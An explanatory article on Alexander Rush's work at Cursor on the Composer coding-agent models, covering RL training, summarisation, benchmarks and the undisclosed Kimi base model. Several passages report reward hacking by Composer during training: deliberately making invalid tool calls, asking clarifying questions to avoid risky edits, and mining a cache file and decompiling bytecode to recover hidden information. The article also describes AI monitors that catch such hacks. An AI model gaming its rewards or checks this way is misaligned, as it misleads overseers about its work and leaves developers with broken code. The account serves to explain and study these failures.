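# Alexander Rush at Cursor: His Work and Views on AI Coding Agents

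## Who is Alexander Rush, and what did he do at Cursor?

Alexander Rush, who goes by Sasha, is a machine-learning researcher specialising in language models, the systems that generate text and code. He was a professor at Harvard and then Cornell for about ten years, and became known for his research on text generation and for the free software and teaching material he produced for the field. From early 2025 until 24 August 2026 he worked at Cursor (legally named Anysphere), the company that makes the AI code editor of the same name. There he helped to build Composer, a series of models that work as coding agents. A coding agent carries out a software task by repeatedly reading and editing files, running commands and responding to the results.

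### From Harvard to Cursor

Rush earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harvard in 2007 and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, according to Coursalytics' *Alexander Rush*, a biography for an online Cornell course. The Org's career profile, *Sasha Rush*, lists two years as a software engineer at Facebook between the degrees and a later postdoctoral fellowship at the company's AI research laboratory. Rush's homepage lists professorships from 2016 to 2026 and a research post from 2019 to 2024 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and publishes software for running them. The Org gives start dates of July 2015 at Harvard and February 2020 at Hugging Face, but Rush's own dates are safer to use.

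In his early research, Rush studied how neural networks can write good sentences. In a 2015 paper, he, Sumit Chopra and Jason Weston trained a network to summarise a sentence by composing a new, shorter one. A year later he and Yoon Kim worked on distillation for translation, in which a small model learns from whole sentences produced by a larger one. Much of his reputation, though, comes from tools. He co-wrote OpenNMT, an open-source translation toolkit, and the paper describing Hugging Face's Transformers library. He also wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, which walks through working code for the network design behind today's language models, and GPU Puzzles, a set of exercises in programming graphics chips. Chris Potts, introducing him on Stanford's CS224U podcast, credited him with "formative work" on how people program machine-learning systems. In 2024 Rush helped start the Conference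 on Language Modeling.

None of the sixteen works that his homepage lists before Composer 2 is about code generation, although his Hugging Face profile includes an article on building a coding assistant from StarCoder, an open code model. His earlier work connects more closely to his later work through post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Zephyr, a 2024 paper on which he was the second-to-last author, describes post-training a small open chat model with the help of larger ones. Post-training became his main subject at Cursor, and his homepage describes his field as post-training "for coding and related tasks".

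The evidence that Rush joined Cursor in early 2025 is fairly firm. The Org lists his start at Anysphere as February 2025. A post of 26 April 2025 by the co-founder Sualeh Asif, which Plushcap summarises, already includes him, described as a Cornell professor, among the people behind Cursor. Rush wrote on 29 October 2025, in a Hacker News thread titled *Composer* (leerob, 2025), that he had been at Cursor for nine months, which points to late January or February. He does not seem to have announced the move, and his reasons for it are uncertain. He came closest to giving one in the same comment, where he wrote that agentic coding fascinated him "both as a researcher and user".

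Rush remained a professor at Cornell for at least part of his time at Cursor. The programming podcast PodRocket still introduced him as a Cornell professor in an April 2026 episode, *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)*. A June 2026 copy of his homepage lists the professorship in the past tense and gives its end date as 2026, without a month. Podcast introductions are often out of date, so the episode is weak evidence that he was still a professor that April.

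### How a coding agent works

This invented example illustrates terms that recur in Rush's account of his work. A shop's software has a function that applies discounts and a test that checks that a $50 item with 10% off costs $45. The function subtracts $10 instead of 10%, so it returns $40 and the test fails. A developer asks the agent to fix the problem.

A language model on its own can only produce text, so software called a harness acts on that text. The harness gives the model the developer's request and a list of tools, runs each tool call the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Here the model first calls for the test to be run, and the harness returns the error "expected 45, received 40". The model then searches the code for the discount function, reads the file, and rewrites the faulty line. It runs the test again, and when the test passes, it reports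 the change to the developer and stops. Composer's tools include file reading and editing, terminal commands, and a search that finds code by meaning as well as exact wording, according to Cursor's launch post, *Composer*.

A rollout is one such attempt from start to finish, including every action and every result. A second rollout on the same task might go quite differently. The model might edit the wrong file or stop after the first error.

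Developers of coding agents usually start with a base model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text and code. A base model may well be able to write the corrected line of the discount function, but it may be much worse at finding the line, checking the fix and stopping at the right point. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains these skills. The model attempts the task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt, or rollout, a number called the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the test passes at the end and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model so that the choices made in high-scoring rollouts become more likely. Over many thousands of tasks, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to passing tests. Cursor reported that Composer picked up some of these habits without specific instruction, including writing and running its own tests.

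An agent that changed the test to expect $40 would also get a reward of 1, and the shop would go on undercharging. Researchers call this reward hacking. The people running the training therefore need to know which behaviour it rewards. In leerob's thread, Rush described one of Cursor's tools for this, a program that goes through all the rollouts and gathers statistics on which kinds of behaviour lead to reward and which searches and commands the agent uses.

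### Why Cursor began to train its own models

Cursor did not develop AI models at first. Michael Truell, now its chief executive, founded Anysphere in early 2022 with three fellow programmers (Fortune, June 2026), his MIT classmates Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark (Fortune, April 2026). They first tried to automate computer-aided design and then turned to programming, according to Metacast's description of an interview with Truell. By March 2026, the company had grown to a valuation of $29.3 billion, and 67% of the Fortune 500 used its product (Fortune, March 2026).

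The editor's best-known early feature was Tab, which suggests the next piece of code while a developer types. Tab runs on a model Cursor built only for that purpose. For bigger requests, the editor used general models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Truell was already saying in his Lenny's Podcast interview (*Michael Truell*) that "every magic moment in Cursor involves a custom model in some way".

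Composer applied the thinking behind Tab to agents. Cursor wrote in its launch post that developers often wanted the smartest model that was still fast enough to use interactively, so they could stay focused. The company tested a prototype agent model, code-named Cheetah, to find out how much speed mattered. Rush wrote in the Hacker News thread that the motivation for the work came from thinking about "a Tab-like agent", and that Cheetah was an "earlier (and dumber)" version of Composer. He thought a model needed a certain minimum of intelligence to be useful, and that above that minimum, speed was very valuable. Some developers in the thread disagreed. One said that the speed of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had never held him up, and that he lost time struggling to get the right output from it. Rush conceded that a smart model was "table stakes".

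Cursor probably had a commercial reason for building Composer as well. It was paying for models from companies that had begun to sell their own coding agents. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* cites unnamed employees who said that Cursor's leaders worried about this dependence, above all after Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding startup, during Windsurf's takeover talks with OpenAI. One of them said that Cursor accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue at one point. The article appears to be a rewrite of another outlet's reporting, so the figure needs better support. Later events showed that the worry was reasonable. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the editor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. *Our decision on Cursor following its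 acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's experience of contract violations by Elon Musk's companies. The reasons Rush himself gave for Composer at its launch were about speed and usefulness.

### The Composer models and Rush's part in them

Cursor released the first Composer on 29 October 2025, the same day the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote about it. Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 followed, very likely before 21 April 2026, since neither release appears among the posts from that date onwards in Plushcap's *Cursor Blog*, a dated index. The index lists Composer 2.5 under 18 May 2026, so Cursor released four versions in less than seven months.

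The evidence that Rush worked on the first model is his own statement on Hacker News, where he introduced himself as a machine-learning researcher at Cursor who had "worked on this project". He spent the day answering developers' questions but would not say which base model the company had used. He also said he would speak the following week at the Ray Summit, a conference about Ray, the software that Cursor used to spread its training over many machines. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025) summarises a later talk about the model, given at another conference by his colleague Lee Robinson, who said that Rush had given an earlier version of the talk.

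Rush wrote Cursor's blog post *A technical report on Composer 2* under his own name. The post identifies Composer 2's base model as Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and outlines two phases of training, first continued pretraining (further practice at predicting text, here mostly code) and then reinforcement learning. The report itself has more than fifty authors, including Rush, though his homepage credits it to the "Cursor Team". He also led an online session on the subject, which Cursor advertised as *Training Composer*.

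The sources show that Rush worked on the models and was one of the main people to explain them in public, but they don't establish that he led the project. *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast by the Silicon Valley investment firm Sequoia Capital, introduces a different researcher, Federico Cassano, as research lead on Composer 2. It is unclear which parts of the system Rush designed or built, or how much he contributed to Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 had become the most popular model in the editor by the time Robinson gave a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026). Robinson attributed its progress to more training environments, new learning methods and more ambitious problems, after roughly a year of training large models.

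### The sale to SpaceX and Rush's departure

A year of that kind of training takes many chips, and Cursor turned to SpaceX for them. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also has an AI division, SpaceXAI. The two companies announced a partnership on model training on 21 April 2026. By June, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about twice its March valuation.

Through the partnership, Cursor also began training a model from scratch, whereas its Composer models had started from other developers' open models. It was using ten to twenty times as much computing power as for any earlier Cursor model and intending the new one for more than programming, as The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported. Cursor introduced the first joint model on 8 July as Grok 4.5, a name from SpaceXAI's own model series. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first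 joint AI model could ship today*, had expected it that day as a rival to the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. It is unclear whether Rush worked on either model.

SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. Cursor (2026) said that it had gone from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates", and that it would now have access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world.

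Rush's last day was 24 August, according to a post under his name. This was ten days after the sale, but the timing does not show that the sale led him to leave. He does not appear to have announced a new position since.

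## How does Rush say a coding agent should be trained?

Rush's main idea is to train a coding agent under the conditions it will meet in use, with the same harness, tools and kinds of request. In his post on Composer 2, he wrote that its reinforcement learning took place in realistic Cursor sessions, on problems covering the full range of developers' requests. He had described the first Composer's training in much the same way. *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), a summary by the software company ZenML of a talk he gave that year, reports that the team wanted to train through the product itself, which in effect meant running a great many copies of Cursor at once and scoring their output.

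One argument for this is that an agent gets better at tools it has practised with. In the talk that AI Engineer published, Rush's colleague Lee Robinson gave the example of Cursor's semantic search, which finds code by meaning. Nearly every model answered questions about a codebase better with the search, but Composer, which had trained with it, improved especially strongly, by 23.5% in relative terms. Concentrating on one product may also make better use of the finite capacity of a model's weights. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its podcast with another colleague, Federico Cassano, devoting all of that capacity to software engineering in Cursor makes the model better at that work and more efficient to run.

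Training an agent in conditions close to the product takes a lot of infrastructure. According to Cursor's team paper, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company ran a second copy of its production servers for training. Each rollout got its own virtual machine with a full development environment, on the same platform that runs Cursor's cloud agents for customers. Cursor deliberately made training differ from the product in some ways. It sometimes made tools stricter about their inputs, to encourage precise calls, and sometimes removed a tool altogether.

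Outside research gives the approach some support. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model inside three existing coding harnesses without changing how they work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the share of bugs the model fixed rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. So reinforcement learning inside a working harness is practical and improves results. But the figures only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from using the right harness.

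### Continued pretraining

Cursor began by training Kimi K2.5 further on data that was mostly code. It used most of the computing power on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. It then trained the model for a shorter period on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and finally fine-tuned it briefly on selected coding tasks.

The usual measure of progress at this stage is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that comes next. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5). At 25%, the loss is 1.39.

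Cursor used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether a lower loss makes a better agent. The link isn't obvious, since predicting the next line of a file is a different task from tracking down a bug over fifty steps. The team gave the model continued pretraining at three levels of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then put each resulting model through the same small round of fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The lower a model's loss before RL, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

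Rush summed this up as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". Three versions of one small model are weak evidence for "reliably". The number of RL steps was also fixed, so the weaker versions might have caught up with more training. The result is still useful because measuring loss takes little compute, and a team can do it before starting a long RL run.

### Scoring attempts against each other

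Rush has emphasized the second phase, reinforcement learning, the most. In leerob's Hacker News thread about the first Composer, Rush wrote that it was the team's main focus and the best way to get a strong interactive agent.

For each task, Cursor runs a group of rollouts from the same starting point. The reward alone is a poor guide to which of their choices to encourage, because a reward of 1 means much more on a task that most rollouts fail than on one that they all pass. The method therefore subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get what is called the advantage.

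Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Training makes the actions in the first and fourth rollouts more likely and those in the second and third less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Tasks that are too easy or too hard therefore waste computing power. In the later stages of training, Cursor picked harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as how many turns the rollouts took. It never trained on the same task twice.

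Many versions of this method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. Du and colleagues do this, but Cursor doesn't. The reason is clear from a second group, in which all four rollouts solve the task but one loses a hundredth of a point for a minor fault.

| Rewards | Advantages (Cursor's method) | After dividing by the standard deviation |
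|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | +0.0025, +0.0025, +0.0025, −0.0075 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

Without the division, the second group barely changes the model, which is appropriate because the difference in scores is trivial. With it, training pushes the model away from the rollout that scored 0.99 more strongly than from the failures in the first group. This is less of a problem for Du and colleagues, because their reward is always 0 or 1 and near-ties cannot occur. Cursor's reward includes small adjustments for length and style, so near-ties are likely to be common. Cursor also dropped a standard adjustment for the length of each rollout, because it biases how long the model's answers become.

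Rollouts also vary widely in length, which causes a further problem. According to ZenML's summary of Rush's talk, a rollout could use between 100,000 and a million tokens and make hundreds of tool calls. If training waited for the slowest one, most of the chips would sit idle, so Cursor runs the rollouts and the training separately. But the model changes before a long rollout finishes, so the resulting training data comes partly from an older version. To limit this, Cursor sends updated versions of the model to the machines running the rollouts, even while a rollout is in progress.

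### The price of a long answer

An agent that gets the right answer after an hour of needless searching is not much use to someone waiting for it. Cursor therefore subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x is a weighted total of the effort in a rollout. It counts the tokens the model uses for thinking, tool calls and its final message, the tokens that tools return, and the number of tool calls and turns. The settings k and q control how the curve bends. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, which are not Cursor's own, the penalty is 2 at x = 3, 6 at x = 15 and 18 at x = 99.

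The penalty rises more and more slowly as effort increases. In this example, the first 3 units of effort add about 0.67 each, the next 12 add 0.33 each, and the last 84 add 0.14 each. A few wasted steps on a simple request are therefore penalized relatively heavily, while the model can still investigate a hard task at length. Cursor reasons that a developer notices every extra step in a quick fix but hardly notices one more in a job that takes hundreds. It found that Composer learned from the penalty to make several tool calls at the same time. This makes sense, since reading ten files in one turn adds less to x than reading them in ten.

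RL also gave Composer 2 some unwanted habits. It began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, at times used only the terminal instead of its other tools, and made to-do lists but left items unfinished. Cursor watched for such behaviour during training and sometimes added a reward or penalty to correct it, alongside existing rewards for coding style and clear communication. According to ZenML's account of Rush's talk, RL also improved how the first Composer edited code. Early in training it made too many edits on too little evidence, but it later learned to search and read more before changing anything.

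### Learning to summarise its own work

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long coding task can easily exceed it. Most harnesses then shorten the record of the work so far, either by dropping the oldest part or by asking a model for a summary. Both methods can lose something the agent needs later. Cassano and Rush instead make summarising part of what the agent learns through RL, as they describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*.

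Composer works until its context reaches a set length. The harness then inserts a request to summarise, and the model thinks about what to keep and writes a short summary. It continues from that summary and some basic information, such as its plan and remaining tasks. A single rollout may include several of these cycles.

The whole chain gets one reward at the end, which applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. This means no one has to specify in advance what a good summary contains. Suppose an agent learns that a certain library version breaks the build. If its summary leaves this out, the agent may reinstall that version and fail, and training will then make summaries like that one less likely. If the summary includes the detail and the task succeeds, training will make such summaries more likely.

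Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned summarising prompt thousands of tokens long. Composer's own prompt said little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 with the tuned prompt, and the errors caused by shortening the context fell by half. The result held whether the model had to summarise at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The comparison used Cursor's internal test, CursorBench, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

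Their main example was a task from the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 that asks the agent to make the 1993 game Doom run on a simulated MIPS processor. An early version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, at one point summarizing more than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000. The summary they print is specific and useful, listing what was still broken and what to try next. It also records that the agent had rewritten the memory system of the user-supplied simulator. The post doesn't discuss whether that change was legitimate or whether it remained in the final solution.

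A single reward for a long chain gives little information about which step went wrong, since one failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final score. For the next model, Cursor added a more precise method, described in its May 2026 team post *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the trainers insert a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and see how the hint changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model to behave at that step as if it had seen the hint. They also keep the reward for the whole rollout.

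### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Some researchers doubt that RL gives a model new abilities. They think it mostly makes the model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. For example, a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before that training.

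Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, code generation and visual reasoning. They gave each model a set number of attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models beat the original models they were trained from when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. RL seemed to have narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

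Cursor replied to this argument with its own results. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the best-of-K score (the best of K attempts at each task) rose. Rush wrote that this suggested the model was "learning new solution paths rather than just concentrating on known ones".

The reply is only partly convincing. Yue and colleagues also found RL-trained models ahead when the number of attempts was small, so a rising best-of-K score counts against their claim only if K is large. Best-of-K can also rise without any new solutions. If the starting model finds a certain fix once in a thousand attempts and the trained model finds it once in twenty, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from under 2% to 56%, though both models could find the same fix. Cursor's result is good evidence that RL did not make Composer 2 narrower over the range Cursor measured. Rush's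 stronger reading may be right, but establishing it would require a comparison with the starting model over a very large number of attempts.

Agents may also differ from the models Yue and colleagues tested. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might go further if a model interacted repeatedly with an environment. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model that could search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the RL-trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts each, and the original solved 77. On mathematics problems without the search tool, both solved 84. This fits Rush's view, since coding agents also work in steps that depend on earlier ones. But the gap is only four questions, and none of the tasks involved programming.

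### Live users and reward hacking

Even if Cursor's training environment closely copies its product, it lacks a real developer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company used its customers' reactions to fill that gap. Rush is not one of the four authors, so the post is evidence of Cursor's practice, not of his views.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then checks the new version on its internal tests and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed matters because it means the feedback is about the current model, or one very close to it.

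Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among users who let the editor choose their model. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The first two effects are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures are also indirect, since a faulty edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed the problem.

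This training led to two clear cases of reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Failing a task earned a negative reward and an invalid call earned none, so Composer did better by deliberately making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

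Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt works like a bug report on the training system. Their argument holds only as far as the reward reflects what users want. In both of these cases the reward didn't, and the staff had to find and fix the flaw.

Reward hacking also became more inventive as the models improved. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. According to Cursor, the model once found a leftover cache file from a type-checking tool, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Both hacks took skill, but they let the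 model recover information it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor caught them with AI agents that monitor the training, which are similar to but more advanced than the program Rush had described in 2025 for finding out which behaviour earns reward.

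## How good were the Composer models, and how sound is the evidence?

Composer 2 came close to the best coding models of March 2026 on Cursor's own test and generally trailed them on public ones, but it cost much less. Rush and his colleagues thought their own test was the better guide. In his post on Composer 2, Rush wrote that public benchmarks often fail to reflect developers' real work: "Tasks are over-specified, solutions are narrow, and the codebases are small."

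Cursor's team report makes the case at more length. SWE-bench and its variants consist mostly of isolated bug fixes. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, covers a wider range of tasks, but many are puzzles, such as computing chess moves. Prompts are also a problem, because a developer's request usually allows several good solutions. A test that accepts only one of them either marks correct work as wrong or needs a prompt so detailed that the agent never has to work out what the developer wants.

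A model may also remember the fix for a public task, because these tasks come from open-source code that models train on. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Most coding tests check only whether the code works, but developers also care whether they can read it, how long the agent takes and what the agent costs.

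The leaks are the strongest part of this case, because they undermine a score whatever one thinks real programming is like. Another of the team's examples is weaker, because it relies on Terminal-Bench, whose puzzles the team had just criticised. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%. Cursor took this as a sign that the test fails to show real differences between models, because the results don't match those on broader tests like Terminal-Bench.

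### CursorBench and the retry-loop bug

In response, Cursor built CursorBench from tasks in its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The prompts are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public tests. Cursor also replaces the tasks as agents improve. The average task in the third version involves more than twice as many files and lines as in the first.

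One task in the report began with an engineer's real complaint. A program scores something and tries again if the scoring fails, up to three times. The second and third attempts had succeeded, but the program still ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts". The engineer pointed the agent to about 35 lines of code and the production logs, and asked it to find and fix the bug.

Those lines look correct. On each pass through the loop, the program starts a timer, runs the scoring and reads the output. The code declares the timer with `using`, a keyword that cleans something up automatically when a block of code ends. Older versions of JavaScript don't have this keyword, so a build tool called esbuild translates it into longer code that does the same job. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild translated it incorrectly. The translated code stored any error in a variable that lasted for the whole loop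 and never reset it between attempts. When a later attempt succeeded, the cleanup code found the error from the failed attempt and raised it again.

An agent that reads only the engineer's file can't see this fault, because it exists only in the translated code. The logs also contain distracting warnings from unrelated services. The task is a good example of what SWE-bench leaves out, since the agent has to work from a vague report, question the obvious explanations and know something about the build tools.

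### The scores of March 2026

The table gives the main results from Cursor's report, in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second from the model's developer. The exception is Opus 4.6's first Terminal-Bench number, which comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard, where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
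|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Composer 2's base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 63.9 | 76.8 / – | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Each Composer model beat the one before it on all three tests, and Composer 2 made the largest jump on CursorBench. Both the report and Rush's post give that jump as 37%, but the scores in the table give about 39% (61.3 / 44.2 = 1.387). The error hardly matters because it slightly understates the gain.

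It matters more that CursorBench is private. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or see how Cursor decides which answers to a vague request are right. Keeping the tasks private protects against leaked answers, but Rush wrote that the team used CursorBench "throughout training and evaluation". A team that keeps checking the same test tends to make choices that raise its model's score on that test, even if the model never trains on the answers. Cursor also chose its base model partly by how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code. So CursorBench probably overstates somewhat how well Composer compares with models from companies that have never seen the test.

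Unlike its rivals, Composer 2 had been trained in Cursor's harness, which gave it another advantage. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it beat Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points when both ran in that harness, but by only 0.7 points when compared with the score that Kimi's developer reported. Cursor described the two models' performance on this test as "similar". Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.5 also did worse in Cursor's harness than in Anthropic's own tests, by 2.0 and 2.4 points, and GLM-5, another Chinese open model, scored 6.4 points lower than its developer reported. The prompt may be part of the reason, because Cursor asked each model to solve the GitHub issue and gave no instructions about writing or running tests.

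Neither comparison is entirely fair. The 8.6-point gap partly reflects Composer's familiarity with the harness, which helps Cursor users but is little evidence of general coding ability. The 0.7-point gap is between scores from two different setups. The choice of comparison matters less on Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2 beat its base model by 14.4 points in Cursor's harness and by 10.9 points against the developer's score. This is the best evidence in the report that Cursor's training added a lot.

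The comparison with the leading models is less clear. Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench and lost to it on SWE-bench Multilingual, while on Terminal-Bench the winner depends on which Opus score is used. GPT-5.4 was ahead on all three tests, even though OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the Terminal-Bench tasks and Cursor counted those as failures. Rush's word "competitive" is fair if it means close behind the best. Composer 2's clearest advantage was its price. Its median cost per CursorBench task was similar to that of smaller models, or of large ones on low-effort settings.

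### Composer 2.5 and the outside tests

Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months later, again with close results. handyai's *Model Drop* lists most of the scores below, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, adds GPT-5.5's best CursorBench result.

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at highest effort | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
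| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at default effort | 63.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |

According to a note on Cursor's chart, quoted by Build Fast with AI (2026), the rivals' scores on the two public tests came from their own developers. These rows therefore also mix different harnesses, though here that probably doesn't favour Composer. Cursor had also updated CursorBench from version 3 to 3.1, so the rise from 61.3 to 63.2 doesn't reliably measure progress.

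Better evidence comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently. Its Coding Agent Index combines three tests and scores each model together with the harness it runs in. Composer 2.5 in Cursor's command-line tool came third with 63, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex (65), both at very high effort settings. Composer 2.5 beat both rivals when they ran at lower effort settings or in Cursor's tool.

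The fast version was also cheaper, at $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort and $1.24 to $2.21 for rivals at medium effort. A task took 6.7 minutes on average, the third-shortest time on the index. These results support Cursor's main commercial claim, that a specialised model can perform nearly as well as the best general ones at a fraction of the price.

In independent tests on Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis measured 64% for Composer 2 and 66% for Composer 2.5, while Cursor reported 61.7% and 69.3%. The scores are close enough to suggest that Cursor ran this test honestly, but Artificial Analysis found an improvement of 2 points between the two models and Cursor found almost 8.

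On SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, a set of especially hard tasks, Composer 2 solved only 12% and Composer 2.5 solved 47%, about the same as Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Composer 2's low score is surprising, given that it came close to frontier models on CursorBench. The two scores suggest that Composer 2 was considerably weaker on difficult, unfamiliar work than Cursor's results implied, and that Composer 2.5 fixed much of this weakness. On the third test, which asks questions about code, the score rose only from 69% to 72%.

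### The dispute over the base model

How much credit Cursor deserves for these scores depends partly on which model it started from, and for months the company would not name it. When Cursor launched the first Composer in October 2025, someone in leerob's Hacker News thread asked whether it was a fine-tune of an existing open-source model. Rush replied that the team's "primary focus is on RL post-training", which didn't answer the question. But he answered "Straight up untrue" to a rumour that Cheetah, the earlier prototype, came from a Grok model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

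Simon Willison noticed that Cursor's announcement also left out the base model, and called Rush's answers "evasive". The description is fair, since Rush ruled out one origin but would not name the real one. As an employee, he may not have been free to say more. He does not appear to have explained the reply since, and his view of the company's silence is not on record.

Cursor again said nothing about a base model when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that this time a developer called Fynn identified the base model within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and read the model's internal name, which began "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for Composer 1.5, and Fynn guessed that it had forgotten to do so again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to employees of Moonshot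 AI, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, but VentureBeat's account is more detailed and fits what congressional investigators later wrote.

Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base but disputed the "just". In a 20 March post reproduced by Dataconomy, he wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base, and that "This is why evals are very different." No outsider can check the computing figure. The two models' scores are very different on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench, but whether they are on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on which of Kimi's two scores one uses.

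Some people also asked whether Cursor had broken Kimi's licence, which allows commercial use but has conditions on attribution. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, congratulated Cursor. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, it described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, which hosted the model. VentureBeat still thought Cursor might not have met the attribution terms at first.

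Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model from the start. Rush's post and the team report, which came out after the discovery, both name Kimi K2.5, and Rush thanked the Kimi team. According to the report, Cursor chose Kimi for its coding knowledge, ability to track changing information, running costs, and performance in the test on Cursor's own code. VentureBeat pointed to a lack of Western alternatives. OpenAI's largest open model, for example, uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion.

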